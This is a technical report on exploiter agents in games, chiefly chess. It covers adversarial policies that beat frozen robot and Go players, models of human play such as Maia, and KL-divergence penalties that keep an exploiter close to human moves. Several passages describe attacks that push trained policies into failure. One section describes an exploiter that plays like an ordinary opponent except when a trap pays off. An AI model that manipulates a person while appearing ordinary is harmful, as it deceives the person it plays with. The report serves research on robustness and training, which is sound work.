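# Keeping Exploiter Agents Close to Human Play: Methods, Costs and Limits

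## Exploiter agents and why they stop playing like people

An exploiter agent is a program that learns to make one particular opponent do badly. It need not play well in general, and often doesn't. Researchers use exploiters to look for a player's weaknesses. Even a player who wins most games can have a weakness that ordinary opponents rarely expose, and a program rewarded for each win over thousands of games against that player will tend to find it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in the fighting game Street Fighter that froze several trained players, so they could no longer learn, and trained a new agent against each. The exploiter ended up winning more than half its games against every one.

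This report uses chess as its running example. A club player wants to know which mistakes lose her the most games. She is the learner, the player whose weaknesses the exploiter looks for, though a learner can also be a machine. The exploiter is a chess program trained against her or, more likely, against a model of her, since no person will sit through that many games. It is meant to steer games toward her weaknesses and so show her what to practice. Without another constraint, however, the program drifts away from human play, and it may win through errors that she would never have made in a normal game. Engineers who test driving software have the same problem when their simulations produce collisions that no real driver would cause.

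### Policy, reward, best response, divergence

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In chess, it gives the probability of each legal move in every position. The club player has a policy even if she could never write it down. On the first move, she might play the king's pawn 70 percent of the time, the queen's pawn 25 percent, and something else the remaining 5 percent. A reward is a number that the agent receives during training. In chess it usually comes at the end of the game, say 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to shift a policy toward actions that bring more reward.

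An exploiter agent may earn the same reward as an ordinary chess engine, a point per win, but it plays against one fixed learner. An engine that trains against itself faces an opponent that improves along with it and punishes its bad habits.

The ideal exploiter would be a best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on a program that plays liar's poker, defines this as the policy that maximizes a player's return against all the other players. Write π_L for the learner's policy and R for the exploiter's total reward in a game:

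π* = argmax over π of E[ R | exploiter plays π, learner plays π_L ]

Because the learner's policy π_L is fixed, her replies can be treated as part of how the board changes after a move. Mathematically, the game becomes a single-player problem.

A best response to one opponent can be a terrible policy against anyone else. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. The best response to somebody who always throws rock is to always throw paper, but an opponent who notices will switch to scissors. In chess nobody can compute the exact best response, so a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how badly the learner can do, and the learner may still have a weakness even if the exploiter finds none.

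To say how far an exploiter has drifted from human play, one needs a human-play model, meaning a program that estimates how likely a person is to make each move, such as Maia, the chess model from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). One also needs a way to compare two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With P for the exploiter's move probabilities in a position and Q for the model's:

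KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over the legal moves a, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 percent, while the exploiter plays them 10, 10 and 80 percent of the time. The divergence is about 3.2 nats, all of it from the third move, which the exploiter plays eighty times as often as people do. Swapping P and Q lowers the result to about 1.6 nats. KL divergence therefore isn't a distance in the everyday sense, and anyone who quotes a figure has to say which policy came first.

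### The simulated robots of 2019

The best-known demonstration of how an unconstrained exploiter behaves is *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which used two-player games between robots in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a soccer penalty shootout. In Sumo, two wrestlers compete in a round arena, with humanoid bodies in one version and four-legged "ant" bodies in another.

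Another group had already trained players for these games for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which each policy practices against old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze one side, the learner (their word is "victim"), and trained a new opponent, the adversary, against it for 20 million steps, under 3 percent of the learner's own training. The adversary could see only what the learner did, not inside its network. It received a reward at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

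In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 percent of episodes, compared with 47 percent for the normal opponent. The adversary played the blocker, but it never stood up or touched the runner. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over anyway. The adversary in Kick and Defend didn't stand up either.

An adversary can't win at sumo by falling over, because a wrestler who falls loses at once. Instead, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One learner fell over in 88 percent of cases while trying to tackle the kneeling figure. Kneeling worked less well against two other learners, with win rates of 62 and 45 percent, lower than those of normal opponents. The adversary did poorly with ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to how much of the learner's view the adversary controls (15 numbers describe an ant's joints and 24 describe a humanoid's), but two body types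 are weak evidence for a general rule.

To test whether any unusual opponent would have done as well, Gleave and colleagues tried one that moved at random and another that exerted no force. In Kick and Defend these won as often as 30 to 50 percent of the time, which suggests that the penalty takers often failed on their own. In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo they won less than 1 percent of the time.

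One test in the paper replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed value. As expected, the blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78 percent of the time instead of 47. Against the adversary, however, it won 99 percent of the time. The adversary, lying in a heap on the ground, had been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

They also examined the learner's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations recorded during play against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations were against other opponents. The activations against the adversary were the least probable. Those against unfamiliar normal opponents were mostly about as probable as fresh data from the familiar one, except in humanoid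 Sumo, where they were as improbable as those against the random opponent. So the adversary had pushed the network away from the states in which it had learned to play. That can't be the whole explanation, because the random opponent pushed it nearly as far and hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. The adversary must have found the particular unfamiliar states that make this runner fall.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then ran the same attack on the retrained runner, and a new adversary won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying prone and tripping the runner. Retraining also made the runner worse against the normal blocker. A runner that practiced only against the adversary forgot how to play the normal blocker, and one that practiced against both lost to the normal blocker 57 percent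 of the time, up from just under half.

Later work extended the result to superhuman players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat the Go program KataGo in over 97 percent of games with adversaries that lose to human amateurs. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a new version of the attack still won 56 percent of games against a KataGo that had trained on earlier versions.

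### Why the reward gives no reason to play like a person

Each of these adversaries had found a good answer to the problem its designers set. The formula for the best response contains the exploiter's policy, the learner's policy and the result of the game, with no term for other human players. We can call the expected loss that a move causes the learner its exploit value. If two moves have the same exploit value against the club player, they tie, even if half her clubmates would choose one and the other is a rook shuffle nobody has tried. If the shuffle has a slightly higher exploit value, training will favor it.

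The club player has also spent years playing ordinary opponents and has fixed many of the errors they punish, so a good share of her remaining errors are in positions that nobody leads her into. Wang and colleagues make the same point about machines, which will usually have found the easy exploits during self-play and learned to resist them.

Still, the reward neither encourages nor discourages human-like play. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave the blocker in You Shall Not Pass an extra incentive to explore behavior that its earlier policies had not covered. It learned to intercept the runner, which they call a natural blocking skill, and succeeded 83.91 percent of the time, more often than the older method did in their experiments. So a fairly normal-looking way to win existed, but training on the reward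 alone had not found it.

In games where both players gain by cooperating, the same indifference can ruin the test. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a coin-collecting game in which one adversary's only goal was a low score for the learner. The adversary stopped collecting coins, so every learner scored zero and the test gave no information about any of them. A version that had to behave rationally did better in the cooking game Overcooked. It showed that an agent that earned 240 points with a copy of itself could drop to 4.6, because the agent relied on partners always moving around each other clockwise.

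Chess already has public bots that resemble exploiters. Volunteers around Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, run bots on Lichess that play people but start the game without a knight, a rook or a queen. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that a network is typically trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games between a Leela network and "human-like" networks, which at first included versions of Maia. The comparison with the club player's exploiter is loose, because these bots target people in general rather than one learner, and a side that is missing its queen has little choice but to play for mistakes.

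Their behavior is familiar all the same. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows a bot retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this objectively worsens its position, and choosing pawn structures that few humans have met. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) adds that the bot often aims for closed positions where the winning plan is hard to see. This style works against very strong players. Titled players, most of them international masters or grandmasters, played more than 400 games against a bot that gives up its queen for a knight. Each side had three minutes plus one second per move, and only one titled player, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead.

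An experiment on the search inside these bots shows how much of this depends on expecting errors. The deeper a normal engine searches, the more its calculations assume that the opponent will find the best reply. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) modifies the engine to freeze its estimate of what the opponent will play after it has examined the opponent's options a set number of times, so the imagined opponent stays weak however long the search runs. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, the normal engine won 35 percent of games when it searched 800 positions per move and 25 percent at 20,000, while the modified engine won 58 and 82 percent respectively. Extra calculation made the normal engine a worse exploiter because its play came to resemble that of an engine facing an equal. Joshi also notes that assuming a weaker opponent makes the search give more weight to moves that beat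 weak players but may be objectively bad.

### Relevance and protection

People may want to keep an exploiter close to human play for two quite different reasons, which are easy to confuse.

One reason to keep the exploiter close to human play is relevance. The club player plays people, so a weakness that appears only after ten moves no human would make will never lose her a game, and an evening spent repairing it is wasted. On this view, the constraint should keep the exploiter to weaknesses that human opponents could reach, which can include some that require strange play. Human experts learned the Go attack of Wang and colleagues and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Records of past human games won't contain an attack like that until someone learns it.

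The other reason is to protect the learner from manipulation. An exploiter that gains from her errors also gains from causing new ones by tempting or confusing her. If she believes she is getting a diagnosis of her ordinary game but is getting a list of ways to trip her, she will practice the wrong things. A chess player who knows what he is playing might not mind, since traps are part of the game. One regular opponent of the odds bots, writing in the same discussion as Kaufman, reports a win rate of roughly 20 percent over some 1,400 games. He kept falling for stalemate tricks in winning endgames, but he says he has become much better at spotting them and thanks the developers.

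Suppose a club chess player can't defend a rook ending a pawn down. The standard method is to keep her rook on her third rank until the enemy pawn reaches that rank, then check the enemy king from the far end of the board. She leaves her rook passive on the back rank instead, and has lost this ending to several clubmates. An exploiter that keeps trading pieces to reach this ending is doing honest exposure, meaning that it brings out an error she also makes against ordinary opponents.

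Suppose she has White and the game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4. Black's usual replies, 3...Bc5 and 3...Nf6, leave the knight on c6 guarding the pawn on e5, and she never thinks of taking it. The exploiter plays 3...Nd4, a poor move that leaves the pawn undefended. She takes it with 4.Nxe5, Black's queen comes to g5, she takes another pawn with 5.Nxf7, and after 5...Qxg2 6.Rf1 Qxe4+ she must either lose her queen or be checkmated. This is a manufactured mistake, one that the exploiter induced and that she would not make against ordinary opponents.

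The trap alone doesn't show whether the blunder counts as honest exposure. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that traps, in which one wrong move hands the opponent a fairly simple win, are abundant even in grandmaster games. Some club players also know the 3...Nd4 trick. If her clubmates played it against her every other week and she kept falling for it, the same blunder would count as honest exposure. The label depends on a comparison with her other games, which requires separate tests.

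Any constraint that ties an exploiter to human play therefore raises two questions. The first is how many weaknesses the exploiter misses, or how much exploit value it loses, because of the constraint. The club player may have wanted to hear about some of those weaknesses. The second question, which is harder to answer, is whether the constraint stops the exploiter from manipulating its opponent into mistakes, or whether the exploiter goes on causing them with moves that a person might well have played.

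## Models of human play and how far they can be trusted

Any constraint that keeps an exploiter close to human play needs an estimate of what people would do. In chess, that estimate usually comes from Maia or one of its successors. If the estimate is wrong in some position, an exploiter can stay close to it and still play in a way no person would.

### How Maia predicts a move

Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, the engine behind the odds bots. Leela learns which moves win by playing against itself, whereas *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* trains Maia on games between people on Lichess. Given a position and the previous six moves by each player, the network returns a probability for every move. Training raises the probability of the move the human played, whether it was good or bad. Maia has nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900,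 each trained on 12 million games. The average Lichess rating at the time was 1525.

The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the human chose. The 2020 test used 10,000 games per rating band. It left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Maia's best scores ran from 50.8 percent for the 1100 version to 52.9 percent for the 1900 version. Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, reached at most 41 percent, and Leela reached 46 percent.

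A weakened engine loses more games, but it doesn't make the same mistakes as a 1200-rated player. The developers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, and most of the weaker versions were worse at predicting people's moves, even those of weak players.

Maia chooses its move without tree search, so it never plays out possible continuations. When the developers let it examine just ten, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because search removes the natural-looking mistakes that the network's probabilities include. Suppose taking an undefended pawn loses a knight three moves later, but half of all 1500-rated players take it anyway. A search that finds the lost knight will favour other moves, which makes it worse at predicting what these players do.

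For very strong players the effect reverses. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model that searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Search raised its overall accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, but it helped for players rated 2300 and above. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3, the newest Maia, gives the highest probability and adjusts those probabilities using an engine's evaluations. Log loss, which is high when a model gave little probability to the move the person played, fell by about half a percent for players rated 2500 to 2800 and by 21.9 percent for players above 3000. Players above 3000 calculate well enough that a model that doesn't calculate mispredicts their moves. For a club player, the version without search is probably the right one.

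### Maia-2 and its successors

The nine original networks are independent of each other, so their predictions can be inconsistent from one version to the next. One version may choose the right move in a position, the next may blunder, and the one after that may get it right again, which isn't how people improve. Each version also learned only from games between players in the same band, so it can't adjust to a stronger or weaker opponent.

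*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The network learns a list of numbers for each rating band, which changes how much weight it gives to different features of the position. It can therefore produce different probabilities for the same board when a 1200 faces a 1900 and when a 1900 faces a 1200. Its accuracy averaged across skill groups was 53.25 percent, compared with 51.39 percent for the best single version of the original Maia. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27 percent of positions, compared with 1 percent for the original. Most positions still did not show this pattern, but Tang and colleagues chose not to force it because some real differences between levels may not follow it.

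Changing only the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, while changing only the opponent's rating did so in up to 6 percent. This helps designers of exploiters, who can estimate how a 1600-rated club player would play against a 1450-rated learner.

Maia-2 gave up something too. It sees only the current position, because Tang and colleagues judged the effect of earlier moves to be small. Later work disagrees. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduce Maia-3, which takes both ratings and the last seven positions as well as the current one. Accuracy rose substantially when they added those seven positions and didn't rise significantly when they went back further. They tested Maia-3 and its rivals on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes:

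| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |

Maia-2 may be at a disadvantage here, since it learned from slower games. Otter (Kumar S, 2026) also learned from slower games, usually ten minutes a side. It reads the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock, and it matches 55.23 percent of human moves. Its accuracy fell by 2.38 percentage points without the clock, and by another 5.24 when the move history was also removed. Kumar S claims that Otter beats Maia-2, but relies on Maia-2's published accuracy instead of running it on the same positions, so the comparison is not like-for-like. Otter's score can't be compared directly with Maia-3's either, because Maia-3 was tested on different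 games.

The best current figure for chess is about 57 percent. Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always make the same choice in the same position, so the highest possible score is far below 100 percent, and the remaining 43 percent are not all errors by the model.

The equivalent model for Go is KataGo HumanSL. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes it as a single network that takes as input the board, both players' ranks and the date of the game, presumably because playing styles change over time. Carlson combined this network with an engine search, as in chess. The search evidence made almost no difference for strong amateurs, but it cut log loss for professionals by 1.82 percent in games from 2014–15 and 2.22 percent in games from 2025. The Go experiments used far less data than the chess ones but showed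 the same pattern.

### Typical, possible, indistinguishable

People who call a chess program human-like can mean that its moves are typical (many people would play them), that its moves are possible (at least one person would play them), or that the program is indistinguishable from a person (an observer can't tell the two apart). An exploiter can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Move-matching accuracy measures only whether the model finds the most typical move. *UniMaia* (2026) therefore also reports expected accuracy, the average probability that a model gave to the move the person played. Suppose 40 percent of players choose one move and 35 percent choose another. A model that gives the second move a 35 percent probability and a model that gives it zero can have the same move-matching accuracy, even though only the first reflects how often people play that move.

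A probability above zero doesn't show that a person might play a move, because the formula that turns a network's output into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Allie puts 0.2 percent of its probability on illegal moves, but that doesn't mean one person in 500 would play them. A move's rank is a better guide. Carlson found that players rated 2500 to 2800 chose one of Maia-3's top 16 moves in 99.9 percent of decisions, so they rarely play a move well outside that list. Club players probably choose lower-ranked moves more often.

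A bot can also be told apart from a person even if each of its moves is typical. Suppose a bot always plays the most popular move, which people choose 50 percent of the time in every position. A person choosing moves with the same probabilities would play the most popular move 40 times in a row in about one in a trillion games, so anyone who studied enough of the bot's games could identify it.

Zhang and colleagues define a human-aligned program as one that behaves indistinguishably from a person. They also modeled thinking time and resignation. They tested several versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Some players wrote that Allie felt human. Others complained about blunders late in the game, although Allie's predictions on recorded games became more accurate as the game went on. The players all knew they were facing a bot, so their impressions are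 hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues leave a proper blind test to future work.

### When the average player is nobody

A model trained on the games of millions of players describes the group as a whole and may not match any individual player. Suppose that after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, half of 1500-rated players always continue 3.Bc4 and the other half always continue 3.Bb5. A perfect model of the group gives each move 50 percent, although no player in the group chooses that way. The KL divergence from each player to the model is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Only a policy that chooses between the two moves at random with equal probability has a divergence of zero.

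The problem grows over the course of a game. Suppose the 3.Bc4 players later attack the king whenever they can, while the 3.Bb5 players trade queens. If the opponent has captured the bishop by then, the current board doesn't show which kind of player the model is imitating. A model given only that board will play 3.Bc4 and then trade queens in a quarter of its games, although nobody in the group does this. A record of earlier moves helps if it goes back far enough, which may partly explain why history improved Maia-3 and Otter.

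Averaging can also hide mistakes. Suppose 40 percent of players find the right move in some position and the other 60 percent make ten different mistakes, 6 percent each. A bot that always plays the most popular move will never go wrong here, although most people do. This may be one reason a bot doesn't always play at the strength of the people it imitates. In the online games that Zhang and colleagues ran, Maia performed like a 1251-rated player against opponents rated about 1100. Against opponents rated about 2500 it performed at only 2138, but a simpler explanation there is that the highest Maia version learned from players rated in the 1900s.

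Researchers have tried to model individual players, rather than players in general, by fitting a model to one person's games. According to Carlson's summary of earlier work, retraining Maia on a single player adds 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy but needs at least 5,000 of that player's games, and doesn't work with about 1,000. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) builds on Maia-2 to need much less data, around 20 games by Carlson's account. Carlson's own method leaves the main model unchanged and learns 32 numbers for each player. It starts to improve predictions after about 60 decisions, or roughly two games. It improves log loss most for the weakest players, by 1.39 percent for ratings of 1000 to 1250, compared with 0.28 percent for 2250 to 2500.

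*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that fitting Maia-2 to individual players improved mean accuracy by only 0.5 percent, and it treats accuracy as a limited way to measure style. I think accuracy is an even more limited way to measure weaknesses.

A club player who mishandles one kind of rook ending may reach it in one game out of thirty, so a model could mispredict all of the player's moves in that ending and its overall accuracy would barely drop.

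### Rare positions and rare moves

All of these scores come from positions in games between people, but an exploiter often steers toward positions with few human examples.

Even in ordinary games, the original Maia and Maia-2 predict bad moves less well than good ones. Tang and colleagues say this is because people try to avoid mistakes, and the mistakes they do make are more random. This is a problem for an exploiter, whose purpose is to exploit the learner's mistakes. The standard tests also leave out moves made with almost no time left, when people blunder most.

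Accuracy can't reveal errors in small probabilities, and log loss barely does. Suppose nobody ever plays a certain rook move, but the model gives it a probability of 1 percent. The other moves lose 1 percent of their probability, which adds 0.01 nats to the log loss, too little to notice in a test. If an exploiter plays the rook move every time, its divergence from the model in that position is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. If the model had given the move a more sensible probability of one in 100,000, the divergence would be 11.5 nats. The model's error would therefore make a penalty on divergence too small by 6.9 nats.

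Carlson found that above a rating of about 2600, Maia-3 no longer responds reliably to the rating it receives. Among players above 2800, engine evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top move had a tactical refutation and the human avoided it, cutting log loss by 41 percent. That figure overstates the engine's benefit because it excludes cases where the human made the mistake, but it does show that Maia-3 predicts blunders that strong players often avoid. The training data are also a problem at this level. Before filtering, 76 to 98 percent of the data Carlson drew from players above 3000 came from declared engine accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, while the data for club players were essentially clean.

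Few experiments deliberately test a human-play model on unfamiliar positions. Zhang and colleagues gave Allie games made of random legal moves, and its top choice was legal 99.9 percent of the time overall and 96.6 percent of the time when the king was in check. Allie had clearly learned the rules, but the legality of its moves doesn't show whether a person would have made similar choices in such bizarre positions.

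In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) examined whether Maia still plays like a human in positions unlike those in its training games. They paired the 1900 version of Maia with Leela as a team against Stockfish. Because Leela chose some of the moves, the team could reach such positions. Whenever Maia and Leela recommended different moves, the researchers picked one at random. They collected 10,000 of these disagreements, then looked for habits that a book on overlooked chess moves attributes to people.

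Maia showed most of the habits attributed to human players. It favored captures and checks more than Leela did, castled more often, and brought out its knights, bishops and queen more readily. Leela played more moves on the edges of the board, which fits the claim that people look toward the center. But Maia was no less likely than Leela to move backward, even though people are supposed to overlook retreats.

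However, the test compared Maia with Leela, not with people in the same positions. If people captured in 30 percent of these positions, Leela in 20 percent and Maia in 50 percent, Maia would pass despite capturing far more often than people do. The positions were also only mildly strange, since Maia had chosen about half of the disputed moves itself and neither partner was trying to confuse it. The test makes it less likely that Maia breaks down as soon as a game reaches unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't show how Maia behaves after an exploiter has played thousands of games searching for positions where it breaks down.

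### Reference policy and stand-in

A human-play model can have two roles in an exploiter's training. It can serve as the reference policy, in which case the exploiter is penalized for departing from the model's move probabilities. It can also stand in for the learner as the exploiter's opponent, playing the moves a club player would make. The same error in the model has different consequences in each role.

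Suppose the reference policy assigns a 10 percent probability to a strange bishop retreat that people play once in a thousand games. The exploiter can play the retreat with little penalty, and the club player then prepares for a move her clubmates will almost never make. If the reference policy instead assigns too little probability to a common trap, the exploiter avoids setting it, and a weakness that loses her real games stays hidden. She can catch the first error by looking up the retreat in a database of games, but the second is harder to catch because the trap never appears in the exploiter's games.

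A stand-in model may have different weaknesses from hers. If it blunders in positions she handles well, the exploiter will steer there and she will get a lesson she doesn't need. If she misplays the rook ending but the model defends it correctly, because most players at her rating do, the exploiter gains nothing by reaching that ending and moves on. One way to catch false alarms is to set up the position and see what she plays, but again there is no such check for weaknesses the exploiter never found.

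Training makes both kinds of false alarm more common than one would expect from the average accuracy. The exploiter receives the same reward whether the stand-in lost through a human mistake or through a flaw in the network, so it will repeat whichever earns more reward. It also gains most from strange moves whose probability the reference policy overstates. Using one network as both the stand-in and the reference policy can compound the problem. If that network gives too much probability to a losing capture, the exploiter can play such captures with little penalty, and the stand-in will also play them too often.

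The two jobs also call for different models. The stand-in should resemble one person, so the averaging problem affects it directly, and the club player's own games are the best data for it. The reference policy has to represent the many people she might meet. If half of them play 3.Bc4 and half play 3.Bb5, then 50 percent each is the right forecast for her next opponent's third move. The model goes wrong only later in the game, if it doesn't keep playing like the opponents who chose the same third move.

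## Penalizing divergence from human play

A designer who has a model of human play can use it as a reference policy and penalize the exploiter for departing from it. The exploiter's reward is then what it gets for making the learner do badly, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between its move probabilities and those of the reference policy. The exploiter can still benefit from an unusual move if the move hurts the learner enough to outweigh the penalty.

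### The objective and its solution

Take a single position. Let v(a) be the exploit value of move a, π(a) the probability with which the exploiter plays it, and τ(a) the probability that the human-play model gives it. Training looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a)·v(a) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected exploit value, and λ in the second term is the penalty weight. At λ = 0.3, each nat of divergence cancels out 0.3 of exploit value. At λ = 0, the exploiter can play the best response from the first section, and as λ grows, its play approaches the human model's.

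*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) gives the same objective for games with any number of players and defines a "regularized best response", the most one player can get after the penalty is subtracted. The paper notes that language model developers use the same kind of penalty when training on human feedback, to keep the model close to a version they trust.

The best π has an exact formula. Suppose the exploiter shifts a little probability from one move to another. At the best π no such shift can help, so adding a little probability must be worth the same for every move the exploiter plays. The derivative of J with respect to π(a) is

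v(a) − λ·ln( π(a)/τ(a) ) − λ

Setting this equal to the same constant for every move gives ln(π(a)/τ(a)) = v(a)/λ minus a constant. Taking exponentials of both sides,

π*(a) = τ(a)·exp( v(a)/λ ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(b)·exp( v(b)/λ )

To get π*, we multiply each human probability by exp(value/λ), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives J(π) = λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π*). The KL term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only best policy.

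If every move in a position has the same exploit value, the multipliers cancel and the exploiter plays exactly like the human model. It departs from human play only where doing so increases the expected exploit value.

The formula also never reduces a possible move's probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that grade reasoning step by step, proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the best policy under the penalty. Human-play models give every move some probability, so the penalty discourages strange moves without ruling any out.

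The same paper rewrites the penalty in a way that shows what it rewards:

−KL(π‖τ) = H(π) + Σ π(a)·ln τ(a)

H is the entropy, which measures how varied the exploiter's choices are. The second term is higher when the exploiter plays moves to which the model assigns high probability. The bot from the previous section that always plays the most popular move gets the highest possible second term but has zero entropy. If people choose that move 60 percent of the time, the bot's divergence is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats.

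### Four moves and five prices

The numbers in this example are invented. The exploiter has four moves, A, B, C and D, which people play with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Their exploit values are 0, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60 points, where a win is worth 1 point. A and B are ordinary moves. C and D are traps, and people hardly ever set D.

| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C (trap) | D (trap) | Expected exploit value | KL(exploiter‖human), nats |
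|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.048 | 0 |
| 1 | 56.9% | 29.9% | 11.5% | 1.7% | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 47.1% | 27.8% | 19.2% | 5.8% | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 7.1% | 26.1% | 58.2% | 0.431 | 2.37 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 4.61 |

At λ = 0.3, the multiplier is exp(0/0.3) = 1 for move A and exp(0.60/0.3) = 7.39 for move D. The four products sum to 1.273, so D's probability is 0.01 × 7.39 / 1.273, or 5.8 percent. The combined share of the two traps rises from 10 to 25 percent. An opponent who saw this position once would have little reason to be suspicious, but the exploiter does more than twice as much damage as an ordinary player would.

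The agent's behavior changes abruptly between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. Always playing D diverges from human play by 4.61 nats. The penalty for this is 1.38 points at λ = 0.3, far more than the trap can gain, but only 0.46 at λ = 0.1. D becomes as likely as A when λ falls to about 0.147, where exp(0.60/λ) reaches 60, the ratio of A's human probability to D's. Halving λ might therefore change almost nothing, or it might turn a mostly ordinary opponent into one that sets traps most of the time.

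The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer had counted a win as 100 points instead of 1, a λ of 0.3 would have had practically no effect. The designer can instead choose a target divergence and let training raise λ when the exploiter's divergence is above the target and lower λ when it is below. *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, describes a standard training method that works this way, although the method is meant to keep each version of a policy close to the previous one. Casper adds that it often performs worse than a simpler method that limits the size of each change.

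No positive λ lets the exploiter reach 0.60. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), a paper on attacking driving software, states more generally that, with a fixed penalty weight, the best penalized policy falls short of the best unpenalized one. The reference policy there is an expert attacker, not a human driver, but the same reasoning applies. Near the unpenalized optimum, moving a small amount of probability back toward the reference reduces the reward very slightly and reduces the penalty by more. The only exception is when the reference policy is already optimal.

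In a whole game, the value of a move has to include everything that happens afterwards, including later penalties. With that change, the formula applies to every position. The penalties add up, so a divergence of 0.113 nats on each of 40 moves comes to about 4.5 nats, about as much as playing one move that people choose 1 percent of the time. Most positions offer no trap, however, so the exploiter can play like a person for thirty-nine moves and diverge only on the fortieth. Casper describes this as a deliberate aim, with the agent imitating an ordinary player except at opportune moments.

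### Which policy comes first

Reversing the order of the two policies in the KL divergence changes what the penalty prevents. Suppose the example has a fifth move, a rook shuffle that people never play and to which the model gives a probability of exactly zero. The exploiter plays the shuffle half the time and otherwise chooses among the four human moves in their usual proportions.

KL(exploiter‖human) is now infinite because the exploiter plays a move that has zero probability under the model. KL(human‖exploiter) is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It weights each move by how often people play it, so the shuffle contributes nothing and the penalty comes entirely from the exploiter playing the human moves half as often.

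Now suppose the exploiter always plays move B. KL(exploiter‖human) is only ln(1/0.30), or about 1.2 nats, because people play B 30% of the time. KL(human‖exploiter) is infinite, because people also play A, C and D, which the exploiter never plays.

So KL(exploiter‖human) forbids actions that people never take, while KL(human‖exploiter) only demands that the exploiter keep playing everything that people play. With the second order, the best policy has a different form:

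π(a) = λ·τ(a) / ( μ − v(a) )

where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the rook shuffle has an exploit value of 0.90 and λ is 0.3, μ is 0.90. The four human moves get about 20, 11, 4.5 and 1 percent, and the remaining 64 percent goes to the shuffle. With the first order and the same λ, the exploiter never plays it.

The first order is the natural choice for the club player, who wants to meet weaknesses that her clubmates could expose. However, it relies on the human model's smallest probabilities, which are the least reliable. In the four-move example, the model's estimate that people play D once in 100 games might be wrong, and the true rate might be once in 100,000. The exploiter at λ = 0.1 would then play D 58 percent of the time, when with the correct rate it would do so about 0.1 percent of the time.

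Machine-learning papers often call the first order "reverse KL". *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it in two-player games, but its reference policy is the agent's own current policy, so the penalty makes learning gradual and has nothing to do with human play. A KL term in a paper about games is therefore not evidence that anyone tried to make the agent human-like.

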